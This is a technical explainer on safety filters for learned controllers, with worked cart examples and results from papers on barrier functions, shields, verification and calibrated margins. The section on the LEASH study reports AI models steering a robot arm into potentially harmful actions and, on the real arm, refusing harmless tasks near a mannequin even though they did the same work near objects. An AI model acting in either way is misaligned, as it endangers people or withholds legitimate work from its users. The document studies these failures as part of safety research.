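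Suppose the cart's filter takes the distance to the wall from a map. It uses the barrier h = d − v²/8 and acts as late as it safely can. At 6 m/s, it applies full braking when the mapped distance falls to 36/8 = 4.5 m. If the real wall is 1 m nearer than the map shows, the cart has only 3.5 m left. Its speed at the wall is

√(36 − 2 × 4 × 3.5) = √8 ≈ 2.8 m/s.

At impact, the mapped distance and the stopping distance from 2.8 m/s are both 1 m. So h is zero, not negative, and the filter detects no violation.

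Any cart going faster than √(8e), where e is the map error, hits the wall at √(8e), and a slower cart hits it before the filter starts to brake. Even a 10 cm error gives an impact at 0.9 m/s. Limiting how fast h may fall helps somewhat. With α = 1, a cart that starts at a mapped distance of 10 m and a speed of 6 m/s hits the wall at about 1.7 m/s if the policy keeps pushing forward.

The first sign of the error is either a mismatch between the map and another measurement, such as a laser rangefinder reading, or a crash. If the designer can bound the map error by e, they can subtract e from the distance, giving h = d − e − v²/8. With e = 1 m, the cart no longer hits the wall, but it stops a metre short when the map is right.

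### A limit that nobody encoded

The quadrotor experiments by Kushwaha and Biron show what happens when a constraint is missing from the safety filter. The benchmark limits every component of the aircraft's state, including its velocities, angles and rotation rates. On Quadrotor 3D, the filter encoded limits on altitude, yaw and yaw rate for the holding task, and only the altitude floor for the tracking task. The aircraft never violated these limits. The table counts steps that broke any of the benchmark's limits, encoded or not.

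| Method | Holding: steps with a violation | Holding: return | Tracking: steps with a violation | Tracking: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAC | 7.0% | 222 | 12.2% | 212 |
| Filter | 6.3% | 223 | 12.6% | 213 |
| Multiplier | 0.0% | 218 | 0.0% | 204 |
| Filter and multiplier | 0.0% | 219 | 0.0% | 204 |

For the limits it did not encode, the filter was no better than having no safety mechanism. It earned a higher return than the multiplier on these tasks, but that advantage almost disappeared once the policy had to respect every limit.

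Encoding the missing limits as barriers worked poorly. Barriers for yaw and pitch reduced the share of tracking steps with a violation only from 12.6% to 8.1%, and the return fell to 200. With a barrier for forward velocity, 21% of episodes violated a protected constraint. Kushwaha and Biron explain that relative degree and actuation authority limit which barriers they can add. In other words, some constrained quantities respond to the action too late or too weakly for a filter that looks one step ahead.

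The multiplier did better because it needs only a cost signal. Training penalized the policy for breaking any limit, and the policy learned to avoid breaking all of them. But the multiplier enforces the extra limits only in expectation, so if the policy proposes an action that would break the pitch limit, nothing corrects it. The filter still helped with the limits it did encode. On CartPole, the multiplier alone left some episodes unsafe, but combining it with the filter left none.

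A missing constraint never appears in the filter's own statistics. To find it, evaluators need a list of limits from another source, such as the machine's manual or an analysis of past accidents, and need to count violations of every limit on it.

### An inaccurate state estimate

Even with the right unsafe set, the filter needs an accurate estimate of the system's state. Suppose the sensors show the cart 6 m from the wall and moving at 5.5 m/s, but the readings may be off by up to 0.5 m and 0.5 m/s. With α = 1, the usual formula requires braking at 2.4 m/s². If the cart is actually 5.5 m from the wall and moving at 6 m/s, the condition requires 3.3 m/s².

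*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) adds a margin for this kind of error. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tested the approach on a Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera. Filters of this type evaluate the barrier at the estimated state and require

ḣ ≥ −αh + ρ,

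where ρ is large enough to cover the worst estimation error. The guarantee applies to the original safe set, provided that the error stays within a known bound.

However, there may be no action that satisfies the stricter condition. When the cart is exactly its stopping distance from the wall, full braking only just satisfies the ordinary condition, so any positive ρ requires more braking than the cart can produce. The designer can leave a margin by computing the stopping distance for weaker brakes than the cart has, so that the cart brakes earlier.

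Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, propose a margin that does not require the error bound in advance. They note that an error in the estimate reaches the machine as an error in the executed action. Their margin is

ρ = γ₁y + γ₂y²,

where y is the size of ∇h·g, the action's influence on the barrier, and γ₁ and γ₂ are positive constants. If the error in the action is at most γ₁, the original set stays safe. For a larger error e, h may become negative, but no lower than −(e − γ₁)²/(4γ₂α). With γ₁ = 0.5, γ₂ = 1 and α = 1, an error of 1.5 lets h fall to −0.25. If the actions are unlimited, this margin works with any valid barrier. With limited brakes, it has the same problem as before.

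Another approach is to look for one action that satisfies the condition in every state the system might be in. This works for the cart, because braking is right in all of those states. It works less well for a robot approaching a pillar. If the pillar may be slightly left or right of the robot's path, steering left is correct in one case and steering right in the other, so neither action satisfies the condition in both. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) finds that these set-based filters become too cautious in such situations, while filters that add a margin at a single estimated state tend to allow collisions as the estimation error grows.

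Their compromise splits the barrier condition in two. The filter takes the worst case over all possible states for the part that doesn't depend on the action, but uses the estimate for the action's effect, so the robot can commit to one side of the pillar. In the cart example, the filter brakes at 3.6 m/s², slightly more than the 3.3 needed. The condition can still fail if the action's real effect differs too much from the estimated one, but the filter can check for this after choosing the action. A second version, which uses a neural network to predict the margin, is faster and less cautious but has no guarantee.

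In simulations of a simple planar vehicle and a quadrotor, both versions prevented collisions, while the competing methods either collided or were overly conservative. Rober and colleagues then ran the learned version on a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, whose position estimate drifted as it walked. An ordinary barrier filter steered the robot into an obstacle, while the learned one guided it through without a collision. This demonstration doesn't establish a failure rate. Both versions also need a bound on the estimation error, and that bound has to grow as the robot walks if it estimates its position by adding up its own movements.

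### When a camera mistakes one state for another

A shield that looks up the current state in a table can fail in a different way, because its camera may report an entirely wrong state. The shield in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) tracks the probability of each possible state, called a belief, and allows an action only if it is likely enough to be safe under that belief.

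Suppose an aircraft is either left or right of the centreline on a taxiway, and steering right is safe only from the left. After the previous readings, the probability that it is on the left is between 0.4 and 0.6. The camera now reports "left". Labelled test images show that it does so 70% to 90% of the time when the aircraft really is on the left, and 20% to 40% of the time when it is on the right. By Bayes' rule, the lowest possible probability of being on the left is now

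(0.4 × 0.7)/(0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54,

and the highest is 0.87. The shield uses the lowest value. It allows steering right if the threshold is 0.5 and blocks it if the threshold is 0.6.

Scarbro and Mangal tested this interval shield on simulated taxiing and on a grid with obstacles. The taxiing simulation used error rates from a real camera system, and the grid's sensor gave only three possible readings for 50 states. They compared the shield with one that tracks a single best-estimate belief and one that uses only the latest reading. A run is stuck if the shield blocks every action. Each result comes from 200 runs of 20 or 25 steps, at the threshold that gave the fewest failures.

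| Shield | Taxiing: failed | Taxiing: stuck | Taxiing: finished | Obstacles: failed | Obstacles: stuck | Obstacles: finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest reading only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% | 1–2% | 98–99% | about 0% |
| Best-estimate belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Interval belief | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% | 6% | 80% | 14% |

The interval shield is the best of the three on the taxiway, but it still fails in a quarter of runs. With the threshold of 0.9 used there, it guarantees only a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, probability of staying safe for 20 steps. Even this holds only if the camera's real error rates lie within the measured intervals, and fog that is absent from the test images could push them outside.

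An older shield tracks which states are possible but ignores how likely they are. On the taxiway, it blocked almost every run from the first step, because every action was unsafe in at least one possible state. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) has the camera system output a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. On a different set of taxiing data, this method failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%, while the interval shield failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%.

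In Scarbro and Mangal's tests, better sensors helped more than better shields. On a version of CartPole where each reading almost identifies the state, every shield they could test finished 97% to 99% of its runs. They couldn't test the interval shield there because it was too slow for the two largest of the four test problems.

### A boundary learned from bad or thin data

A learned barrier can be wrong even with a perfect map and sensors, because its training labels can be wrong. If an engineer labels a recorded state as unsafe only when the cart crashed within the next half second, some doomed states will be labeled safe. A cart 4 m from the wall at 6 m/s can't avoid a crash, but under full braking the crash comes a second later, so the state is labeled safe. A network that fits these labels perfectly will put its boundary too close to the wall. The barrier can also be wrong where data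 are missing. If the log contains no speeds above 3 m/s, the network has to extrapolate the barrier's value at 6 m/s and may get it wrong.

A good fit to the training data does not rule out either problem. *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) warns that a network can violate the invariance condition almost everywhere even with zero training error, because training checks only a finite number of points. In *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023), neither the episode reward nor the network's prediction error reliably separated good barriers from bad ones. The paper proposes measuring how fully a barrier satisfies the conditions and how much of the state space it covers. Both measures are needed because an empty safe set satisfies every condition but is useless.

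Formal verification checks the whole state space instead of a sample. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) applied it to four small trained barriers, and two failed. One of the two had not been fully trained, and its boundary cut into the unsafe region, so the filter would have treated some forbidden states as safe.

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, made such checks practical for larger networks. Their program divides the state space into small regions and computes simple upper and lower bounds on the network, its gradient and the dynamics in each one. If the bounds show that the barrier condition holds throughout a region, the region passes. If they show that it fails somewhere, the program has found a counterexample and the barrier is invalid. Otherwise,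 the program splits the region in two and checks each half.

The program verified all six test barriers. It took 1.7 seconds on one that took an older solver more than ten minutes, and the older solver ran out of time on two others. The hardest case, a pole on a cart, took 36 minutes and about 3 million regions. That system has only four state variables, so verification still takes a lot of computation for more complex machines.

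*Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) adds each counterexample that verification finds to the training data and retrains until the barrier passes or time runs out. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) builds verification into training by computing the loss over whole sets of states, so a total loss of zero proves that the barrier is valid.

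Verification would catch the cart's bad labels, because no available braking can stop the cart from hitting the wall when it starts at 4 m and 6 m/s. But the verification program takes the dynamics and the set of permitted states as given, so it would pass a barrier built around a misplaced wall.

Verifying a barrier requires a trusted model of the dynamics. V-OCBF lacks one, and its proof covers only a single step in an ideal case without learning errors. Tayal and colleagues also describe how earlier methods that learn from recordings fail. Some fit a barrier to expert demonstrations and ignore states outside them. Others penalise uncertain states, which often makes the safe set much smaller than necessary.

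### Harm that has no formula

Some harms are hard to write as a function of the state. A robot arm can follow a collision-free path and end it by lowering a phone into a bowl of water. A designer could forbid that case, but not every similar case in an ordinary kitchen. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) argues that barrier functions address only hazards that someone can specify in advance as state constraints. Its system has an AI model judge each action instead.

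The robots take their commands from general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra. LEASH adds three safety gates. The task gate examines the user's instruction and the camera images before planning starts. The action gate examines each proposed action. The commit gate pauses a longer movement just before the robot opens its gripper or pours something. At each gate, a fast decision model gives the proposal a safety score between 0 and 1, and the gate blocks the proposal if the score is at or below a threshold. Failing the task gate ends the task, while failing either of the others makes the planning model look for another approach. The planning model and the gates share 13 written rules, such as keeping electrical devices out of liquids.

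Zhu and colleagues tested LEASH on 92 simulated tasks, with three runs of each, and on 13 tasks with a real robot arm and harmless props. Human reviewers judged every run and counted potential harm as well as actual harm, so carrying a knife over someone's hand counted. The table shows how often runs were harmful.

| Model controlling the robot | Simulation, without LEASH | Simulation, with LEASH | Real arm, without LEASH | Real arm, with LEASH |
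|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | – | – | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

Harm fell for every model, and the share of tasks completed safely rose. It is less clear how much of this improvement came from the gates, because the models without LEASH did not receive the written rules and the study did not test the rules without the gates. In simulation, the task gate blocked only about half of the unsafe instructions, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused the rest themselves.

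A separate gate may be useful because it checks for risk directly every time. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tested twelve AI agents on 91 hazardous household scenes, such as closing a microwave door while a cat is in the way. When asked directly, ten of the twelve judged more than 87% of the hazardous instructions to be risky, but when controlling the robot, only two refused in more than 70% of episodes.

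A barrier filter with a correct model gives the same guarantee for any policy, even an untrained one. LEASH replaces the proof with a judgement, so its safety depends heavily on the model that proposes the actions. When GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol was in control, at most 2 of the approved actions that the researchers could check at each gate were unsafe. When GPT-6 Luna was in control, between 25 and 33 unsafe actions passed the action gate, depending on the decision model. LEASH also gives no bound on how often a gate will be wrong in a new kitchen. On the real arm, the task gate was less accurate than in simulation, probably because the camera images were worse.

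The gates are also slow. Each judgement takes 1.5 to 2 seconds, and the cart would travel 9 to 12 metres in that time at 6 m/s. The commit gate checks only for gripper openings and pouring, so other dangers that arise during a long movement go unchecked.

A barrier could have prevented some of the remaining harm. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Luna sometimes moved the arm erratically and struck the tabletop. A table's height is easy to write as a function of the state, so it makes sense to use a barrier for collisions and a judging model for hazards that depend on what the objects are.

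### When the unsafe set is too large

Most of the remedies above make a filter more cautious, and they can make it too cautious. Suppose a robot 0.6 m wide has to drive down a corridor 1.5 m wide, and the designer adds a 0.5 m margin to each wall. That leaves only 0.5 m, so the robot doesn't fit and every position in the corridor counts as unsafe.

A larger margin can make a system less safe, because it can leave no action that satisfies all of the filter's conditions. If the filter then stops the robot, the task fails. If it uses slack instead, it executes whichever action breaks the conditions least, and the guarantee no longer applies. On CartPole, balancing the pole sometimes requires driving the cart towards the end of its track, so wide margins on both position and angle can rule out every available force. When Kushwaha and Biron multiplied their margins by eight, no action could satisfy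 all the conditions, and all ten SAC policies failed a safety test, whereas all ten passed with no margin.

Blocking an action can also cause a different harm. The rule-based glucose shield prevented low blood sugar but caused many more cases of high blood sugar.

Judging models can also be too cautious. Two of the real-arm tasks in the LEASH study involved moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a knife. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra completed most tasks of this kind safely even without LEASH. Apart from Grok 4.7, no model tested on the real arm ever completed either task, with or without LEASH, even though a mannequin stood in for the person. When the researchers replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip, the same models started work at once. Zhu and colleagues suspect that built-in safety rules make the models overcautious around people. The table counts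 these runs as harmless, although a kitchen assistant has to be able to work near people to be useful.

An unsafe set that is too large is easy to detect because the robot stops, takes detours or fails to finish. Tests should record violations, how often the robot completes its task, and how often the filter finds no permitted action. If the filter blocks too many actions, a more accurate map or sensor lets the designer reduce the margin without reducing protection.

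## When the dynamics model is wrong or the actuators are too weak

Even with the right unsafe set and an exact reading of the state, a filter can let a machine crash if it mispredicts what an action will do or if no available action is strong enough to prevent the crash. Kushwaha and Biron prove a theorem that gives explicit conditions on both the predictions and the available actions for a single step of their filter.

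### Two conditions for a safe step

Their filter predicts the barrier value after the step and requires

predicted h(next) ≥ (1 − η)h(now) + ρ − ξ,

where ρ is the margin and ξ is the slack. The true h(next) is then at least (1 − η)h(now) if two conditions hold:

- The true h(next) falls short of the prediction by no more than ρ.
- The slack ξ is zero.

The predicted next value of h exceeds (1 − η)h(now) by at least ρ, and the error lowers it by at most ρ, so the actual next value is at least (1 − η)h(now). If both conditions hold at every step, a system that starts with h ≥ 0 never leaves the set. Once h is negative, the filter is designed only to keep it from falling further, so it does not steer the system back into the set.

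The condition on the error is stricter than it needs to be, because many actions pass the check by a wide margin. When the cart is 10 m from the wall and coasting at 2 m/s, its barrier value is 9.5 m now and 9.3 m after the next step, while η = 0.1 requires only 8.55 m. The prediction could be wrong by 0.75 m and the barrier value would still meet the requirement. The model mainly has to be accurate where the filter is close to correcting the action.

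### A cart with weak brakes

The cart's barrier, h = d − v²/8, assumes that the brakes can deliver 4 m/s². Suppose they deliver at most 3. At 6 m/s and 4.5 m from the wall, h is zero, and a filter that acts as late as possible starts full braking. The cart now needs 36/6 = 6 m to stop, so it hits the wall at

√(36 − 2 × 3 × 4.5) = √9 = 3 m/s.

When the wall is in the wrong place on the map, h stays at zero until the impact. With weak brakes, h turns negative as soon as the braking starts and reaches −1.1 m at the wall. A program that compares predicted and measured values of h would detect the weak brakes, but too late to prevent this collision.

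As with errors in the state estimate, a margin cannot help at the boundary. In the first 0.1 s of full braking, h falls by about 0.15 m more than the model predicts. Setting ρ to 0.15 m covers this error and restores the first condition, but the second condition then fails because no action satisfies the constraint at h = 0.

The remedy is again to build the barrier for weaker brakes. With h = d − v²/6, full braking starts 6 m from the wall and neither condition fails, but a cart with good brakes also starts braking 1.5 m sooner than it needs to.

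A low rate α gives some protection against unanticipated errors. With α = 1 and the original barrier, a cart that starts 10 m away at 6 m/s never has to brake harder than about 2.6 m/s², even if the policy keeps pushing forward, and the weak brakes can achieve this. So α, which affects only performance when the model is exact, can determine whether the cart crashes when the model is wrong.

### Why margins fitted to data failed

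Designers rarely know how large the model's errors are, so they estimate them. Kushwaha and Biron recorded a trained policy with a little random noise added to its actions and fitted a dynamics model to the recordings. They then set each margin to cover 95% of the model's errors on held-out episodes.

The margins covered 94% to 96% of errors on fresh episodes from the same policy, as intended. They covered far fewer on the policies that reinforcement learning later produced, with a median of 31% on Quadrotor 3D tracking and 3% for the worst quadrotor policy.

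The cause was that the actions in the data depended almost entirely on the state, with noise accounting for only about 3% of their variation. Suppose the cart's log comes from a driver who always brakes at u = −v/2. The correct model for a 0.1 s step is next v = v + 0.1u, but next v = 0.95v fits the log equally well, and in that model braking has no effect.

Something similar happened on Quadrotor 3D. The fitted effects of the four motors on vertical speed were wrong by +37%, +352%, +92% and −238%. The fourth estimate had the wrong sign, so the model predicted that more thrust from that motor would push the aircraft down. The model was still accurate for the policy that had supplied the data, because the errors cancelled out for the actions that policy usually took. Coverage fell as a policy's actions moved further from those usual actions.

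Kushwaha and Biron tested three changes on the two quadrotor tasks that involve holding a position:

- **More varied actions.** They raised the noise from 0.02 to 0.3 and fitted the model again. The errors in the motor effects shrank to 0.1% on Quadrotor 2D and at most 25% on Quadrotor 3D. For the policies furthest from the original one, coverage rose from 0–4% to 18–96% on Quadrotor 2D and from 17–52% to 83–98% on Quadrotor 3D.
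- **Recalibration alone.** They kept the poor model and recomputed the margins from the new policy's errors. Coverage recovered, but the margins grew by a factor of 5 to 13. For the altitude constraints, the most that the motors could change the barrier value in one step was then only 0.71 and 1.9 times the margin.
- **Data from the new policy.** They fitted the model to the new policy's own episodes, and coverage on held-out episodes was 96%. A designer who relied on this would probably have to refit the model each time training changed the policy much.

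More varied actions are the most useful of the three because they correct the model itself. The next table shows coverage on trained policies for each task with recorded-policy data, with the median policy first and the worst second.

| Task | Little noise | More noise |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor 2D, holding | 72% / 3% | 96% / 18% |
| Quadrotor 2D, tracking | 54% / 18% | 88% / 39% |
| Quadrotor 3D, holding | 80% / 10% | 96% / 85% |
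| Quadrotor 3D, tracking | 31% / 15% | 93% / 78% |
| Walker | 23% / 7% | 64% / 29% |
| HalfCheetah | 18% / 0% | 53% / 2% |

Collecting data with varied actions is riskier on a real machine, and even in simulation these actions occasionally made an episode diverge. In one such episode the yaw angle passed 180°, where the recorded value jumps to −180°. That single jump distorted the whole fit until the team treated angles as positions on a circle.

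Low coverage does not always lead to violations, because the margin matters only near a barrier. In the final tests, at most 3% of quadrotor steps came that close. The share was 69% on Walker and 99% on HalfCheetah, because a fast runner gains reward by staying at the speed limit. So the two tasks with the worst models also most needed a good margin.

### Adjusting the margin during training

For the two running robots, Kushwaha and Biron let the margin change as the policy trained. After each step, they updated it by

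ρ ← ρ + c(0.95 − covered),

where c is a small constant and "covered" is 1 if the latest error was within the margin and 0 if it was not. An error outside the margin raises ρ by 0.95c, and an error inside lowers it by 0.05c. The two balance when 95% of errors are inside.

Replacing the fixed margin with the adaptive one cut the share of steps on which the trained policies broke the speed limit from 31.9% to 2.4% on Walker and from 72.3% to 0.0% on HalfCheetah. It also lowered the return by 16% to 18%, as expected when the reward is for running fast.

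The update controls only the long-run share of uncovered errors, so the uncovered 5% could all fall in the one second when the robot is closest to a limit. The margin also stops adapting when the designer freezes it at the end of training. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) applies a related method to a different kind of filter, which switches to a learned fallback policy when a network rates the proposed action as unsafe. The fallback is only the safest policy according to the network's estimates, so switching at a better time does not guarantee a safe recovery.

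### What conformal calibration can promise

Split conformal prediction is a standard way to turn recorded errors into a margin with a stated probability. The designer collects n errors, sorts them, and uses the one in position

k = ⌈(1 − p)(n + 1)⌉,

where p is the acceptable chance that a new error is larger and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 errors and p = 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest. With only 18 errors, the formula asks for the 19th of 18, so no finite margin will do.

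The method doesn't require the errors to follow a particular distribution, but it does require them to be exchangeable, meaning that the recorded errors and the new one are equally likely to occur in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Changing the policy breaks exchangeability. If the cart's log contains only gentle braking, weak brakes cause few errors in it, and a new policy that brakes hard will produce larger errors than any in the log.

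Even with an unchanged policy, the promise covers one error at one step. A designer who wants a whole episode to be safe has to divide the permitted risk among all the steps and constraints. With 500 steps, 8 constraints and a total risk of 5%, each check may fail with probability

0.05/(500 × 8) = 0.0000125.

The formula then needs about 80,000 calibration errors to give a finite margin, which would be the largest of those errors. Kushwaha and Biron had roughly 16,000 on Quadrotor 3D. They didn't have enough on any of their Safe-Control-Gym tasks, so they tested complete episodes of the finished system instead.

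*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) avoids the division by giving each recorded run a single score, its largest model error. For a 5% risk, 19 runs are then enough for a finite margin. But the margin changes the filter's actions, which change the model errors, so the margin can be out of date as soon as the designer installs it.

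They give an example where this makes a safe system unsafe. The state is a single number x that must not go below zero. The model assumes that x changes at rate u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, so the model has the sign of the action's effect wrong. The calibration runs use a constant u = −0.3, which happens to raise x, and all of them are safe. A margin that covers 90% of these runs is about 1.34. To satisfy its condition with that margin, the filter chooses a positive u, which actually lowers x. At x = 0 the model error is twice the margin, and every run becomes unsafe. A wider margin makes this worse because the filter then pushes harder in the wrong direction.

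Their remedy is to recalibrate in rounds and limit how much each round can change. After running the current filter and computing a new threshold q, they choose a margin r that satisfies

r ≥ q + κ|r − r_old|,

where κ bounds how much the largest error can change for each unit of change in the margin. The last term pays in advance for the effect of the new margin on the errors.

They tested this on a simulated robot in a maze with 17 round obstacles, aiming to cover 90% of runs. A margin calibrated only once covered 66.8%, ordinary recalibration in every round covered 87.2%, and their method covered 99.8%. Their margin settled within about two rounds. All three versions avoided every collision, so the test showed no safety benefit from the better coverage. The method also needs a value for κ. The theoretical bound behind it grows exponentially with the length of the run, and an estimate of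 κ from a few gentle runs would be hard to rely on if the model had a wrong sign.

### When no action does enough

An exact model does not help if the actuators are too weak. Actuation authority is how much the available actions can change the barrier value within one step. Kushwaha and Biron divide it by the margin before training, and treat a ratio below 2 as a warning that the filter will often need slack.

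The form of the slack penalty also affects whether a filter violates a condition it could have satisfied. Suppose the policy proposes an acceleration of +2 and the barrier permits at most 0. If the filter minimises (u − 2)² plus 1,000 times the slack, it executes exactly 0. If it minimises (u − 2)² plus 1,000 times the slack squared, it executes about 0.002, because the squared penalty is almost zero when the slack is small. Kushwaha and Biron use the first form, so any slack in their results means that no available action satisfied every condition, provided the weight is large enough.

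Their two navigation tasks show how much control authority can vary for the same robot. The robot, Point, has one input that pushes it along its heading and another that turns it. On the Circle task, it earns reward for circling and has to stay inside a square. The filter had no unsafe episodes, including under a delay and a constant error in the actions, and used slack on only 0.3% of steps. The multiplier method was unsafe in 11% of episodes and the fixed-penalty method in 3%.

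On the Run task, the robot runs along a corridor and must not touch the walls. If it is drifting towards a wall while facing straight down the corridor, pushing does not slow the drift. With its heading 5° off that line, only 9% of the push acts sideways. The robot has to turn before pushing, and a filter that looks only one step ahead cannot plan that. The filter used slack on 10.6% of steps, and 26% of episodes were unsafe.

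The dynamics model did not cause these failures. On these tasks, the margins covered at least 97% of its errors, even for policies that behaved very differently from the one that had supplied the data. Increasing the margin did not help either, because it only required more from an action that was already too weak. None of the five SAC policies passed a later safety test with any margin up to eight times the original.

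The warning ratio was 0.91 on Run and 1.38 on Circle. It ranked the tasks correctly, but it would also have discouraged using the filter on Circle, where the filter worked. The ratio also doesn't account for the policy's behavior. On Run, policies trained with PPO used slack on only 1.5% of steps and were unsafe in 10% of episodes, with a lower return. They may have avoided situations where the filter had too little control authority.

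Several constraints can also conflict when they depend on one actuator, as on CartPole. For systems with linear dynamics, *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026) computes a lower bound on the actuator capacity that remains after meeting all the constraints with their margins. The system stays safe as long as some action satisfies them all. A ratio computed separately for each constraint would miss a conflict between them.

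### Guarding against the worst case

If the actuators are strong enough but the model is uncertain, a robust barrier is the most direct remedy. The designer bounds the model's error in the rate of change of the state by a number r, and the filter requires

predicted ḣ ≥ −αh + ‖∇h‖r,

where ‖∇h‖ is the length of the gradient of h. This covers an error in any direction. The guarantee is as strong as the ordinary one if r really is a bound, but the system behaves as if the worst case were always happening.

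*Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (Kamaldar, 2026) compares robust and adaptive barriers in a simulation where a car with unknown drag must stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front. The gap was on average 6.27 m longer than required with the robust barrier and 0.53 m longer with the adaptive barrier, which updates its estimate of the drag while driving. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the extra distance that robustness requires, because the robust barrier's bounds also allowed for drag that pushes the car forward.

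In another of Kamaldar's simulations, a drone had to fly through a gap of 0.4 m in an unknown crosswind. The robust filter allowed for a wind force of up to 3 N from any direction, and the real force was 1.8 N. Its safety margins around the two obstacles overlapped, so the drone stopped in front of the gap. With the adaptive filter, the drone flew through.

The adaptive method accepts every action that the robust one accepts, and often more. Kamaldar proves that it keeps the system safe even if the estimates never become accurate. However, the proof requires the unknown quantities to be constant and to enter the equations linearly, and it assumes that the effect of the action is known. The guarantee could therefore cover a cart on an unknown slope, but not one with brakes of unknown strength. The adaptive car came within 0.17 m of its limit, compared with 2.81 m for the robust one, which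 leaves little margin for effects that the equations omit.

*Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) also allows for errors in the effect of the action. These are harder to handle because their size depends on the action the filter is about to choose. Weak brakes, for example, don't affect a cart while it is coasting and matter most when it brakes fully. The method builds on backup policies, which keep a permitted action available despite actuator limits. That guarantee fails if the simulated recovery differs from the real one. In the cart example, the simulated cart would stop in 4.5 m, but the real cart needs 6 m.

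### Margins from an uncertainty estimate

A single worst-case bound makes the filter equally conservative in every state. *CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) instead varies the margin with the state. Before policy training, it fits several neural networks to a million recorded transitions. Each network predicts the change in state and how widely the real change is likely to scatter around that prediction. The filter averages the predictions and shifts the predicted next state by a multiple of the average scatter before it checks the barrier.

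CAPSULE was trained on three simulated running robots with a speed limit: Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah. Across five seeds, it had fewer violations than three methods that limit expected total cost, with similar returns. On HalfCheetah, however, all the methods still had many violations. The published comparison doesn't include a version of the filter without the uncertainty term, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from that term.

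The estimated scatter may not capture the errors that matter most. It depends on the state but not on the action, because Narava and colleagues found an action-dependent estimate harder to learn. But the quadrotor models went wrong on unfamiliar actions. The formula also averages the scatter that each network predicts and leaves out the disagreement between networks. If one network predicts a speed of 1 m/s and another predicts 3 m/s, each with a scatter of 0.1 m/s, the filter uses 2 m/s with a scatter of 0.1 m/s.

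CAPSULE also penalises the square of the slack, so the filter uses a little slack whenever it corrects an action. A large weight keeps the amount tiny, but the second condition still fails slightly on those steps.

### Looking further ahead

None of these margins would have helped the robot in the corridor, which needed to plan ahead. The controller by Kaypak and colleagues, which learns both its barrier and its dynamics model, plans 25 to 40 steps (0.5 to 0.8 seconds) ahead. It samples many action sequences and simulates each with an ensemble of networks. If a sequence violates the barrier condition at some step, the controller replaces the actions up to that step with the opening actions of a safe sequence. It then executes the first action of the best sequence and plans again.

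If five attempts produce no safe sequence, the controller ignores the reward and searches for actions that maximize the margin in the barrier condition. This happened early in training, became rare later, and did not happen in the final tests.

The team compared the controller with a similar planner that uses a learned classifier of safe and unsafe states, to separate the effect of the barrier from that of planning. The table gives results from 1,000 simulated episodes per task and method. Success is the share of episodes in which the robot reached its goal.

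| Robot and task | Safe episodes, barrier | Safe episodes, classifier | Return or success, barrier | Return or success, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, circle | 100% | 100% | 1,195 | 1,275 |
| Unicycle, goal | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 90.8% |
| Car, circle | 100% | 89.5% | 1,154 | 1,239 |
| Car, goal | 100% | 100% | 98.0% | 77.4% |
| Point mass, circle | 100% | 100% | 1,107 | 1,149 |
| Point mass, goal | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |

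The classifier did well in five of the six tests, so planning ahead probably accounts for much of the safety. The barrier mattered most for the car on the circle task. A car must turn its wheels before it can change direction, which resembles the problem in the corridor. However, nobody has tested this controller on the Run task. For the point mass, the sensor that labels states as unsafe already allowed for the robot's speed towards each obstacle, so the designers had supplied something like the cart's stopping distance.

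The first condition still applies with planning. Kaypak and colleagues prove that the real system satisfies the barrier condition, on average over the random disturbances, if the chosen action exceeds the requirement by a margin at least as large as the effect the model's errors could have. Training encourages this margin in states the robot has visited, but nothing enforces it elsewhere. The model's errors also build up over more steps in longer simulations.

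The probability guarantee also weakens over longer periods. In the circle task, the car's episodes lasted 20 seconds, at 50 steps per second. The bound on its chance of leaving the safe set was close to zero over 25 steps, but over 40 or 50 steps it rose whenever the car came near a wall.

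## Checking a claim of zero violations

In an early version of their comparison of filters, penalties and multipliers, Kushwaha and Biron (2026, *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*) reported a violation rate of exactly zero on both CartPole tasks. They later corrected the comparison. When they re-evaluated the filtered PPO learner, for which they had also reported zero, about 14% of its steps broke a constraint.

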